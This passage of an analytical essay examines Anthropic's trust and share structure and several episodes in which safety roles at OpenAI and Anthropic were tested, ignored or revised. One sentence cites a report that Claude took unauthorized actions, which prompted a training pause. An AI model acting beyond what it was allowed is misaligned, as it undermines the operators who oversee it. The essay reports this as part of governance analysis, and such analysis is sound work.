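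It was unclear whether this clause was the failsafe. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the analyst read a different provision as making the Class T shares permanent unless the trust itself chose to convert them. The analyst thought this reading "seems crazy" and suspected a misunderstanding. But loops came to a similar conclusion about the version of the certificate in force in October 2026, under which converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority. Nothing in the certificate let other shareholders override the trust, so any way of doing that had to be in the trust agreement.

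The trust agreement and a "Voting Agreement" that the trust had apparently signed were both still private in October 2026. The Voting Agreement might, as loops points out, oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way. loops urged Anthropic to publish both documents and thought the stock market listing might lead it to do so. Unless the listing papers include the trust agreement, the lawyers' 2023 description remains the best guide to how shareholders could change the agreement, but it gives no percentages.

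A trustee considering a confrontation can read the agreement and work out whether the founders and investors have the votes to strip the trust of its powers. Because the agreement is secret, staff, customers and governments can't check this and so can't tell whether the trust is a strong or weak overseer.

### Empty seats

The trust was also slow to fill its seats. An earlier version of it, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021 and was due to elect its first director in 2023. The trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It appointed Vas Narasimhan in April. Jay Kreps, who had held another of the trust's seats for about two years, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust therefore had four directors for a few weeks at most,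 and Kreps's seat was still empty in early October.

The trustees have also changed. Of the first five, only Shah remained by the time of the listing. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. The fifth seat was vacant. Because four trustees can split evenly, three must agree before the trust can do anything controversial.

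None of these distinguished trustees comes from AI safety research, unlike Christiano, though Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it intends trustees to have. This gap matters less for choosing directors, since trustees can take advice on candidates. It may matter more if they ever have to decide whether a director was right to allow a particular model's release.

### Five kinds of share

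In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give seven co-founders a majority of the votes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Two months later it completed the listing, in which the public bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company now has five classes of share.

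| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, employees, founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
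| T | The trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Anthropic has only one Class F share and one Class T share. The founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them can direct the share, because the LLC votes as a majority of its members choose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of three of the other six members, who include his sister Daniela.

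### What 50.1% of the votes can decide

The founder share does not carry a fixed number of votes. It carries however many are needed to make up 50.1% of the total. If the ordinary Class A shares have *N* votes and the founder share has *F*, then

*F* / (*F* + *N*) = 0.501, so *F* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *N* ≈ 1.004*N*.

*N* is roughly 12 billion. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, and roughly a third of those are non-voting shares held by Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund. The founder share would then carry about 12.05 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion ordinary shares, the founder share would gain just over a billion votes, so the company can raise any amount of money this way without weakening the founders' majority.

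The buyers in the listing paid about $93.5 billion and, on the same estimate, got less than 5% of the general vote. The founders also own around 240 million ordinary shares each. If they voted those shares the same way as the founder share, they would together have about 57%.

This majority decides ordinary shareholder proposals and elects three of the seven directors. Only the trust's share carries a vote on the other four seats. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, rightly warns against treating the two powers as portions of one vote. The founders could win every general vote and still face a board on which the trust had chosen most of the directors.

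The listing did strengthen the founders' position on the board. Before it, common shareholders elected two directors, the Amodei siblings, and investors with preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The founders now control the general vote that fills all three seats. A director who answered to outside investors might have sided with either the founders or the trust, but the founders can now replace a director in that seat who sides with the trust too often.

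The founders' votes may also affect the failsafe. If Anthropic has kept a threshold of 85% of general votes for overriding the trust, and the founder share counts towards it, nobody can reach 85% without the founders, because everyone else has only 49.9%. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the ordinary votes, some of which they already own. Anthropic's lawyers presented the failsafe in 2023 as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. Under these assumptions, it would protect stockholders only when the founders agreed with them. It would also let founders who had quarrelled with the trustees remove the trustees' powers if most other shareholders agreed.

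Seventy per cent would still be hard to reach during a public dispute about safety, because large funds would be wary of appearing to vote against caution. It would be easier if the share price had halved since the trustees intervened. Anthropic may also have raised the threshold or excluded the founder share from the count, as it previously excluded the trust's shares. How well the trustees are protected against the founders depends heavily on these details.

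### The fourth seat

Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. Business Standard reported in September that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some issues, and Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These accounts suggest that the board's Nominating and Governance Committee can refuse the trust's candidate for one designated seat and send the choice to an employee vote.

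Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects companies to keep executives off such committees, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust's power over the board therefore allows an executive who is also the chief executive's sister to help judge the trust's candidate.

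She is only one member, and the others can outvote her. Even if the committee never refuses anyone, the trustees know when they draw up their list that candidates for this seat must be acceptable to people other than themselves. The committee also receives advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee. It cannot block the appointment, but it has time to argue against it.

Employees are harder to predict. The co-founders receive none of the employees' special stock, so they do not cast these votes themselves. Anthropic's staff may include many people who joined because they worry about AI and would welcome a strict director. But most staff also own ordinary shares whose value depends on the company's growth, and OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly backed their chief executive when they had to choose sides. Anthropic's employees might well support the trust in a vote about one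 seat in a calm year, but a vote held the week after the trustees had tried to stop a profitable release could become a referendum on Dario Amodei.

This matters because the trust elects only four of the seven directors, a majority of one seat. Without the seat that needs outside approval, it would lose that majority.

### A board vote with and without a vacancy

Suppose tests on a new model go badly and a director moves to delay the release for two months. For simplicity, assume the directors chosen by the trust support the delay and those chosen by the founders oppose it.

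| Situation | For delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | 4 | 3 | The delay passes |
| One trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | A tie |
| All seats filled, but one trust director sides with management | 3 | 4 | The motion fails |
| One trust seat empty, and one founder-chosen director supports delay | 4 | 2 | The delay passes |

Under Anthropic's charter before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in it. With Kreps's seat empty in October 2026, this rule meant that Dario Amodei would have decided an even split, although the trust had the right to a majority. It isn't clear whether the rule survived the listing. If it did, every vacancy among the trust's directors gives the chief executive a casting vote.

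If the rule has gone, a tied motion fails, so a tied vote to stop a release would let the release go ahead. If the company's rules instead required the board to approve each dangerous model, a tie would block the release. Frazier found no such requirement in the prospectus, and without one, management can proceed when the board ties.

Boards rarely vote in blocs like this. Directors elected by the trust have the same duties as the others and may agree with management, while one elected by the founders may be alarmed by the test results. Most boards also try to agree before they vote, so three determined directors can sometimes get a delay without a majority. But their bargaining power depends on what would happen if the talks failed, and an empty seat reduces it.

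The trustees could largely avoid this problem by filling their seats quickly. Finding a director for a company of this size takes time, especially as many qualified people have investments or employers that compete with Anthropic. Even so, more than four months is a long time to leave open the seat that completes a majority. An obvious precaution would be to choose a replacement before anyone resigns.

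### An attempt to replace the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei. Popular AI notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They have to work through the directors, even if they learn that Amodei has hidden a serious safety failure and decide he should go.

1. At least three of the four serving trustees agree to act.
2. They speak to the four directors they elected. If all four agree, the board dismisses him by four votes to three, and the trustees need do nothing else.
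3. If one director refuses, the trustees can remove that director and elect another. For three of the seats they can do this themselves. If the reluctant director has the designated seat, the replacement needs further approval, which could mean a refusal by the nominating committee and a vote of employees.
4. The new majority dismisses him and appoints a successor.

How quickly and secretly the trustees could act depends mostly on whether step 3 is necessary. OpenAI's directors were able to act overnight because the four who wanted to dismiss Altman already had the votes. Anthropic's trustees could do the same with four willing directors. If they first had to replace the director in the designated seat, the chief executive's sister would hear of it through the committee, and the chief executive could start calling staff and investors weeks before the vote.

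A vacancy could leave three trust directors against three others on a motion to dismiss Amodei. If he voted, the motion would fail in a tie, because a casting vote would not help the side that wants him out. If he abstained, it would pass by three to two. Under the earlier charter, his conflict of interest would have prevented him from using the tie-break, but he would not have needed it because a tie would already have defeated the motion.

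He would also keep some formal power if he were dismissed as chief executive. The founders' majority could keep him on the board, which OpenAI's staff and investors could not do for Altman. His successor would then report to a board that included him, his sister and a third director whom the founders had chosen.

The trust has one important advantage over OpenAI's 2023 board. Altman came back because the directors agreed to leave and to appoint people he could accept. Anthropic's four directors could also resign under pressure, but the trustees would choose their replacements. The founders would therefore have to persuade the trustees as well, who have no shares to lose, or find enough shareholders to override them. Directors under pressure could also look to the trustees for support.

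The Trust does not solve the problem of a walkout. Trustees who thought that most of the researchers would leave with Amodei would face the same choice as OpenAI's directors. The seven founders include several of the company's leading researchers, so a dispute with all seven would be worse than losing one popular manager.

Money would be less of a problem than it was at OpenAI. Anthropic depends on several suppliers rather than one. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the stock but have no general votes. Suppliers do have contracts that govern financing and unpaid rent, but Zinner adds that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion over the long term, mostly on computing power, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. But it expects to net about $117 billion from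 its share sales. A new chief executive could therefore pay the first year's bills even if every lender became nervous, which would give the directors some time to explain themselves.

### What happens as founders leave

Lichtenberg reports that the founder share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, observes that this could be five years away or thirty. The share therefore has an expiry date of a kind, but it depends on how long the founders stay, whereas Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a fixed period.

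The share keeps its 50.1% even as the LLC loses members. With seven members, four have to agree, but with three, two are enough, and those two could be the Amodei siblings. Each founder can also keep a say in the LLC after parting with 98% of their stock, so founders who honour their pledge to give away 80% would keep all their control while losing most of their financial interest in the company.

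If the founders cannot agree, the founder share's votes split in the same proportion as the ordinary shares' votes. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three, while the ordinary shares vote 60% to 40% for a proposal. The founder share's votes then also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore let ordinary shareholders decide general votes, over which they otherwise have almost no influence. It would not give them any of the trust's seats.

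Once the founder share no longer exists, ordinary shareholders will elect the three general directors. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, with only one group up for election at a time. Companies once widely used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. An investor who bought most of the ordinary shares would normally need more than one annual meeting to replace all three general directors, and the trust would still have its four directors.

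The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left, and the voting rules support that expectation. The trustees, who choose their own successors and can serve any number of terms, would then be the strongest group in the company. That is reassuring if they remain independent and capable, but if they become complacent, the only people outside the trust who could easily replace them are shareholders with a large enough supermajority. Anthropic has also considered what happens if the trust's share disappears or passes to someone who does not share the mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

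### Trustees with no money at stake

The best argument for the trust is that it lets people who cannot get rich from a reckless release choose most of the directors. Hart and Zingales's small shareholder sells because her own gain outweighs her small share of the guilt, but trustees have no stake to sell. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to dismiss the trustees, and they have no vote on replacements. They have given up real power, since the chief executive of Meta or SpaceX can remove the whole board.

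Anthropic's leaders kept some influence over who the trustees are. The company's board, which included Dario and Daniela Amodei, chose the first five, who then began choosing successors in consultation with the company. People tend to pick colleagues who resemble them and whom they expect to get on with. But somebody had to make the first appointments, and founders who wanted obedient trustees could simply have not set up a trust. The original choice also matters less each year, since four of the first five have left, although the one who remains, Shah, is the chair.

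Owning no shares removes one motive for trustees to be reckless, but it gives them no reason to confront the company's leaders. A trustee who provokes a crisis at a company worth $1.5 trillion can expect months of hostile attention, and within a year will need the other trustees' votes to stay on. Anthropic's promise of financial independence also covers only the trustees, not the directors they elect. Companies often pay directors in shares, as Anthropic noted when it explained why boards tend to favor stockholders. A director chosen by financially independent trustees may therefore still have a lot of money that depends on the next model's success.

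No clash between the trust and the founders has become public in more than three years. The trustees may have prevented bad decisions quietly, by appointing directors whom management did not want to disappoint, or they may never have opposed anything the founders cared about. The public record is consistent with both possibilities, so it is not yet evidence that the trust constrains the founders.

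The Trust's power is also poorly suited to controlling the decisions that worry people most. The trustees choose directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company that releases the model. The company could release a dangerous model within a week without bringing the question to the board. The directors could order a delay if they heard in time. If they did nothing, the trustees could replace them, but the model would already be out.

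Anthropic could connect the trust to these decisions with a fairly small change, by requiring a majority of the trust's directors to approve the release of any model above a stated level of danger. An empty seat or a tied vote would then delay the release, giving the company a reason to want the trust's seats filled. Anthropic would have to put the rule in its charter, since it can rewrite its safety policy by itself. The founders would keep all their seats, but some releases would be slower. Whether they accepted the rule would become clear the first time the directors refused to approve a model.

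## Whether safety roles hold when a release or a rival presses

Anthropic's trust has never publicly opposed the founders, and OpenAI's directors have dismissed a chief executive only once. Staff and managers decide far more often whether to follow a safety rule, usually in the weeks before a launch, when testers want more time and a competitor is about to release its own model. Outsiders can examine several such decisions made at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2022. Most of the accounts come from the companies or from former employees with grievances, so nearly all the sources have a stake in how the events are described.

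### Skipping the joint safety board

One of OpenAI's early checks on releases was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel with Microsoft that was responsible for reviewing new models for serious risks before the public could use them. In 2022 Microsoft began testing a version of its search engine, Bing, in India with an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, without the panel's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied his account and then confirmed it. Kokotajlo also said that the panel learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

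OpenAI's directors found out by accident when an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, according to a book excerpt by Keach Hagey that *The Wall Street Journal* published in March 2025. Neither Altman nor Brockman had raised the matter in the meeting. That winter Altman also told the directors that the panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found approval for only one.

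A similar dispute arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of the model. Hagey reports that Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the panel to review it. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he told her he had not said that. This is evidence about Altman's candour, but it doesn't show that OpenAI released Turbo without a review.

The test in India is the clearest public case of a company ignoring a written safety role. It is weaker evidence about chief executives, because Microsoft ran the test and nobody has shown that Altman wanted it. Microsoft's engineers may have thought that a small trial of a preliminary model did not count as a release. The panel could review only what people brought to it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI. If she is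 right, the directors could not tell whether the check was working. Schuett's internal auditors would help, because they need no expertise in AI to compare a list of launches with a list of approvals.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It assigned a preparedness team to test models for severe risks and allowed the company to release only models rated "medium" risk or lower with their safeguards in place. An early test of these rules was GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

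That July, *The Washington Post* reported that staff had about a week for the safety tests, and that leaders had planned a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to finish the tests but admitted that the schedule was tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful. In September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that staff had relied on incomplete data, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o above an internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. In its own safety report, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion as borderline medium, a level the framework permitted.

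Going by the published ratings, a longer test would not have blocked GPT-4o. The rule held only in that the team ran the tests and the model passed. But the framework did not guarantee the team any minimum time, so whoever chose the launch date also chose how long the tests could take. Ana, the invented safety lead who receives the final model two days before its release, has the same problem. Nobody knows what OpenAI's leaders would have done if the model had failed a test the day before the launch party.

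When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks that can hold up a release and said it would handle persuasion through other policies. There are reasonable grounds for this, since persuasion is hard to measure and rarely causes the sudden mass harm that a weapon can. But it also means that later models can't fail the framework's tests on persuasion, the measure that reportedly caused trouble for GPT-4o.

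### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving its share and managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned in the week of GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

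Once OpenAI had dissolved the team, it could no longer keep its promise by supplying the computing power later. Until then, it could have argued that the promise was not yet broken, because it had not specified when the computing power would arrive. Spread evenly over 48 months, the team's share after ten months would have been only about 4% of the total (20% × 10/48), and the company might have planned to supply most of it later. OpenAI also needed a great deal of computing power to serve ChatGPT's users.

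The promise specified who would receive the chips but made nobody responsible for providing them. Sutskever was a co-founder and, until November 2023, a director, but he and Leike could only ask for the chips. Schuett's advice to give each task a single owner applies to budgets as much as to tests. If one executive had been responsible for delivering 5% a year, Leike could have told the board in the first year who had fallen short and by how much.

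### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if another company releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other company's. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to make the adjustment, as with other decisions under the framework.

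An exception written in advance is better than one improvised during a launch. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause, and journalists could then ask which rival it meant and what evidence it had. But unlike the rule suggested for Alder, the careful company in the invented race, the clause leaves management to judge what the rival has done.

The promise about overall risk is less protective than it sounds. A company that measures only its own contribution will keep finding it small, and the more careless its rivals are, the smaller it will look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one careless release raises the yearly chance of a severe accident from 1% to 4%. Four other companies then relax their safeguards, and each adds half a percentage point. Each can say it has barely changed a danger another company created, but together the four have raised the risk to 6%.

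### Stricter safeguards, after a late amendment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out AI Safety Levels, which require stronger protection as models become more dangerous. The third level, ASL-3, applies to models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but decided it could no longer rule it out and applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included filters that block dangerous biology requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy to run it.

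Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended the security standard it was about to apply. The amendment excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that handle the weights, and by insiders working for a state. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, pointed out how soon the standard took effect after this change. Defending against one's own engineers is very hard, so the narrower standard may have been the only one Anthropic could honestly say it met. If so, the amendment removed a requirement that might have delayed the model.

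The rest of the episode is the best public example of a company following a safety rule at commercial cost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a later reply in which Amodei lists the biological safeguards among steps that were "very costly to us commercially". The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from biologists. A company without the rule could more easily have waited for proof of danger.

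Even so, it is hard to say that the rule constrained anyone. The written role belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. No evidence has emerged that either man wanted to release Opus 4 without the filters. Amodei has said that trials measuring how much the models help people with biology gave concerning results, which would have been reason enough to use the filters even without the rule. The rule may still have settled the details in advance, so nobody had to argue over them in the week of the launch.

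### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy made a much more demanding promise. If the company could not show that its safeguards were adequate for a more dangerous model, it would pause training until it could, whatever competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the strictest measures in the second group. Anthropic also promised regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

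Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had not acted as it had hoped in 2023. It also thought that a single company might be unable to meet some of the highest security requirements. Kaplan told *TIME* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors went ahead.

The first reason is a better argument for rewriting the thresholds than for removing the pause. If a company cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, it could reasonably require more caution until the tests improve, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The point about security is stronger, because a rule that no company can satisfy would stop Anthropic indefinitely and leave others free to continue. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and made the promise anyway. Critics could fairly conclude that Anthropic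 kept the promise only while it was easy to keep.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the change in a public list of complaints about Anthropic in October 2026. He also objected to the company's "frontier compliance framework", a second document that he described as weaker and as having no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He answered the wider criticism by listing sacrifices the company had made that year, including supporting California's AI safety law and delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that many of these were real sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

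Anthropic does not seem to have broken any procedure in February. Under earlier versions of its policy, the procedure was for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose amendments and for the board to approve them after consulting the trust. Directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority of the board. The promise was in a policy, not the charter, and the people who could amend the policy agreed to drop the promise.

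### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A leader can also weaken a safety role by removing the person who holds it, and outsiders may find it very hard to tell whether this has happened. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases.

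OpenAI told reporters that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but it did not publish the details.

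Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these groups oversee safety at OpenAI.

| | What the researcher has said about the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, orally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job. |
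| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission for recruiting, asked for the access to end, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. |
| Balesni | He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He says he worked with other companies on a shared commitment, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details first. |

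Balesni's work concerned monitorability, which is how well people can check a model by reading its written reasoning. On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, *The Information* published an article about a technique behind the model that raised security concerns. The researchers deny leaking it and point out that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

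Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous technology has good reason to punish people who are careless with secrets, and an honest researcher can still break a rule. But OpenAI might also have enforced its rules more strictly against people whose outside contacts had become inconvenient. OpenAI could give an independent reviewer its written reasons without publishing any secrets. Until that happens, outsiders can't choose between the explanations with much confidence.

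The three researchers were dismissed well after METR published its report in late August and OpenAI released Astra in early September, so the timing doesn't fit a simple story in which they were blocking a launch. None of them had written authority to stop a release. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust, so the order to leave came from within the safety organisation, but this doesn't show who made the decision.

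The dismissals may weaken safety roles even if they were justified. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and they ask the company to clarify how employees may work with outside organisations. Staff who don't know which conversations could get them fired will have fewer of them, and the committee will hear less. This supports the defenders' case for precise rules, which would protect employees as well as the company. It also supports their case for independence, because Schuett and the IIA want only the board to be able to dismiss auditors, and none of the three had that protection.

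### Six weeks without a rule

In late November 2026 Anthropic accepted a delay that its own policy no longer required. Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

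Anthropic had taken several steps, which some reports described as a delay to a release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. It had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

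Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks is about half of it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) is less impressed. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, models how policies might change the speed of AI development. It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks, and with it much of the progress that a new model depends on.

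Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Lifland's group estimated that the wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

The estimates don't measure the cost to Amodei. A delay could lose customers and still do little to postpone dangerous AI, because rivals and Anthropic's own researchers would carry on. Yet the commercial cost is uncertain too. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $105 billion, and Amodei's stake of about 2% would have gained about $2 billion. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such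 as that weekend's rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but the rise makes it unclear whether announcing the delay cost Amodei anything.

The timing has other possible explanations. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and faced growing criticism from safety researchers who had once been close to it. Just before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is a fair reason to think the delay is real but does not show how much it changed Anthropic's plans.

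Employees may have influenced earlier pauses as well. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei also signed it. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses in training that OpenAI and Anthropic made that summer. Staff used their influence to bring back a chief executive in November 2023, and they can also use it to press for caution when enough of them are worried.

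Anthropic used a kind of written rule in its summer pause. Product teams stopped developing new features, and about 150 of their engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such a rule can work because it makes the engineers who want to build new products responsible for finishing the repairs first. But management wrote this one after the incidents, for a pause it had already chosen.

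In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. The steps are therefore evidence about Amodei and his colleagues, but hardly any evidence about the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic accepted the six-week delay nine months after removing the promise that might have required it. Amodei has said the delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory, but he has not named anyone outside management who could insist on an extension. If he changed his mind in December, the announcement would make an early restart embarrassing but would not prevent it. A less worried successor would have even more freedom, because the announcement does not commit Anthropic to delay any later model.

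A defender of founder control could reasonably count this in Amodei's favour. If the founders are as careful as they say, their discretion produced more caution in November than the policy demanded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds Anthropic's record more mixed, with the company sometimes doing the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes not. Outsiders who depend on a leader's judgment have to accept both kinds of decision.

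### The missing veto

There is no clear public case of a safety officer, committee or board at any frontier AI company stopping a model release that the chief executive wanted. The decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest why such a case would be rare.

| Decision | Who held the written role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | The joint safety board | Microsoft ignored the role |
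| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | Nobody had a duty to supply it | Managers reportedly refused requests |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | The preparedness team | Staff followed the rule in about a week |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | The chief executive or a designee | OpenAI loosened the rule in advance |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic narrowed the rule, then followed it at a cost |
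| Promise to pause, 2026 | The board, after consulting the trust | Anthropic removed the rule |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Safety staff with no power over releases | The two sides dispute the reasons |
| Six-week delay, 2026 | Nobody, as far as is known | Leaders chose restraint without a rule |

Outright defiance is the least common outcome. The one clear example comes from before either company had published a safety framework, and a partner company was responsible. Leaders who can amend a rule rarely need to break it, so counting broken rules will make the companies look more obedient than they are.

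Reviewers come closest to having a veto when the decision is made below the chief executive. *Reuters* reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm's proposal to use AI in lending decisions after an internal ethics review. Google had also blocked new features for reading emotions. Reviewers can therefore stop a product that a sales team or a customer wants. Refusing a sales team is easier than refusing the chief executive, though, because the chief executive will usually back the reviewers or not hear of the matter. Toner's demand for proof in 2022 exposed two missing approvals, but it is not known to have stopped anything.

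OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest written power over releases. Stokel-Walker distinguishes between having the legal right to intervene and using it. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have intervened several times or never.

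The absence of publicly known vetoes seems to be better evidence against frequent vetoes than against occasional ones. Suppose the public has a 5% chance of learning about each case in which a committee stops a chief executive, and that each case leaks independently. Ten such cases would all stay secret about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10), but fifty would all stay secret only about 8% of the time. If the chance of disclosure were 20%, ten cases would all stay secret only about 11% of the time. Both disclosure rates are invented for illustration.

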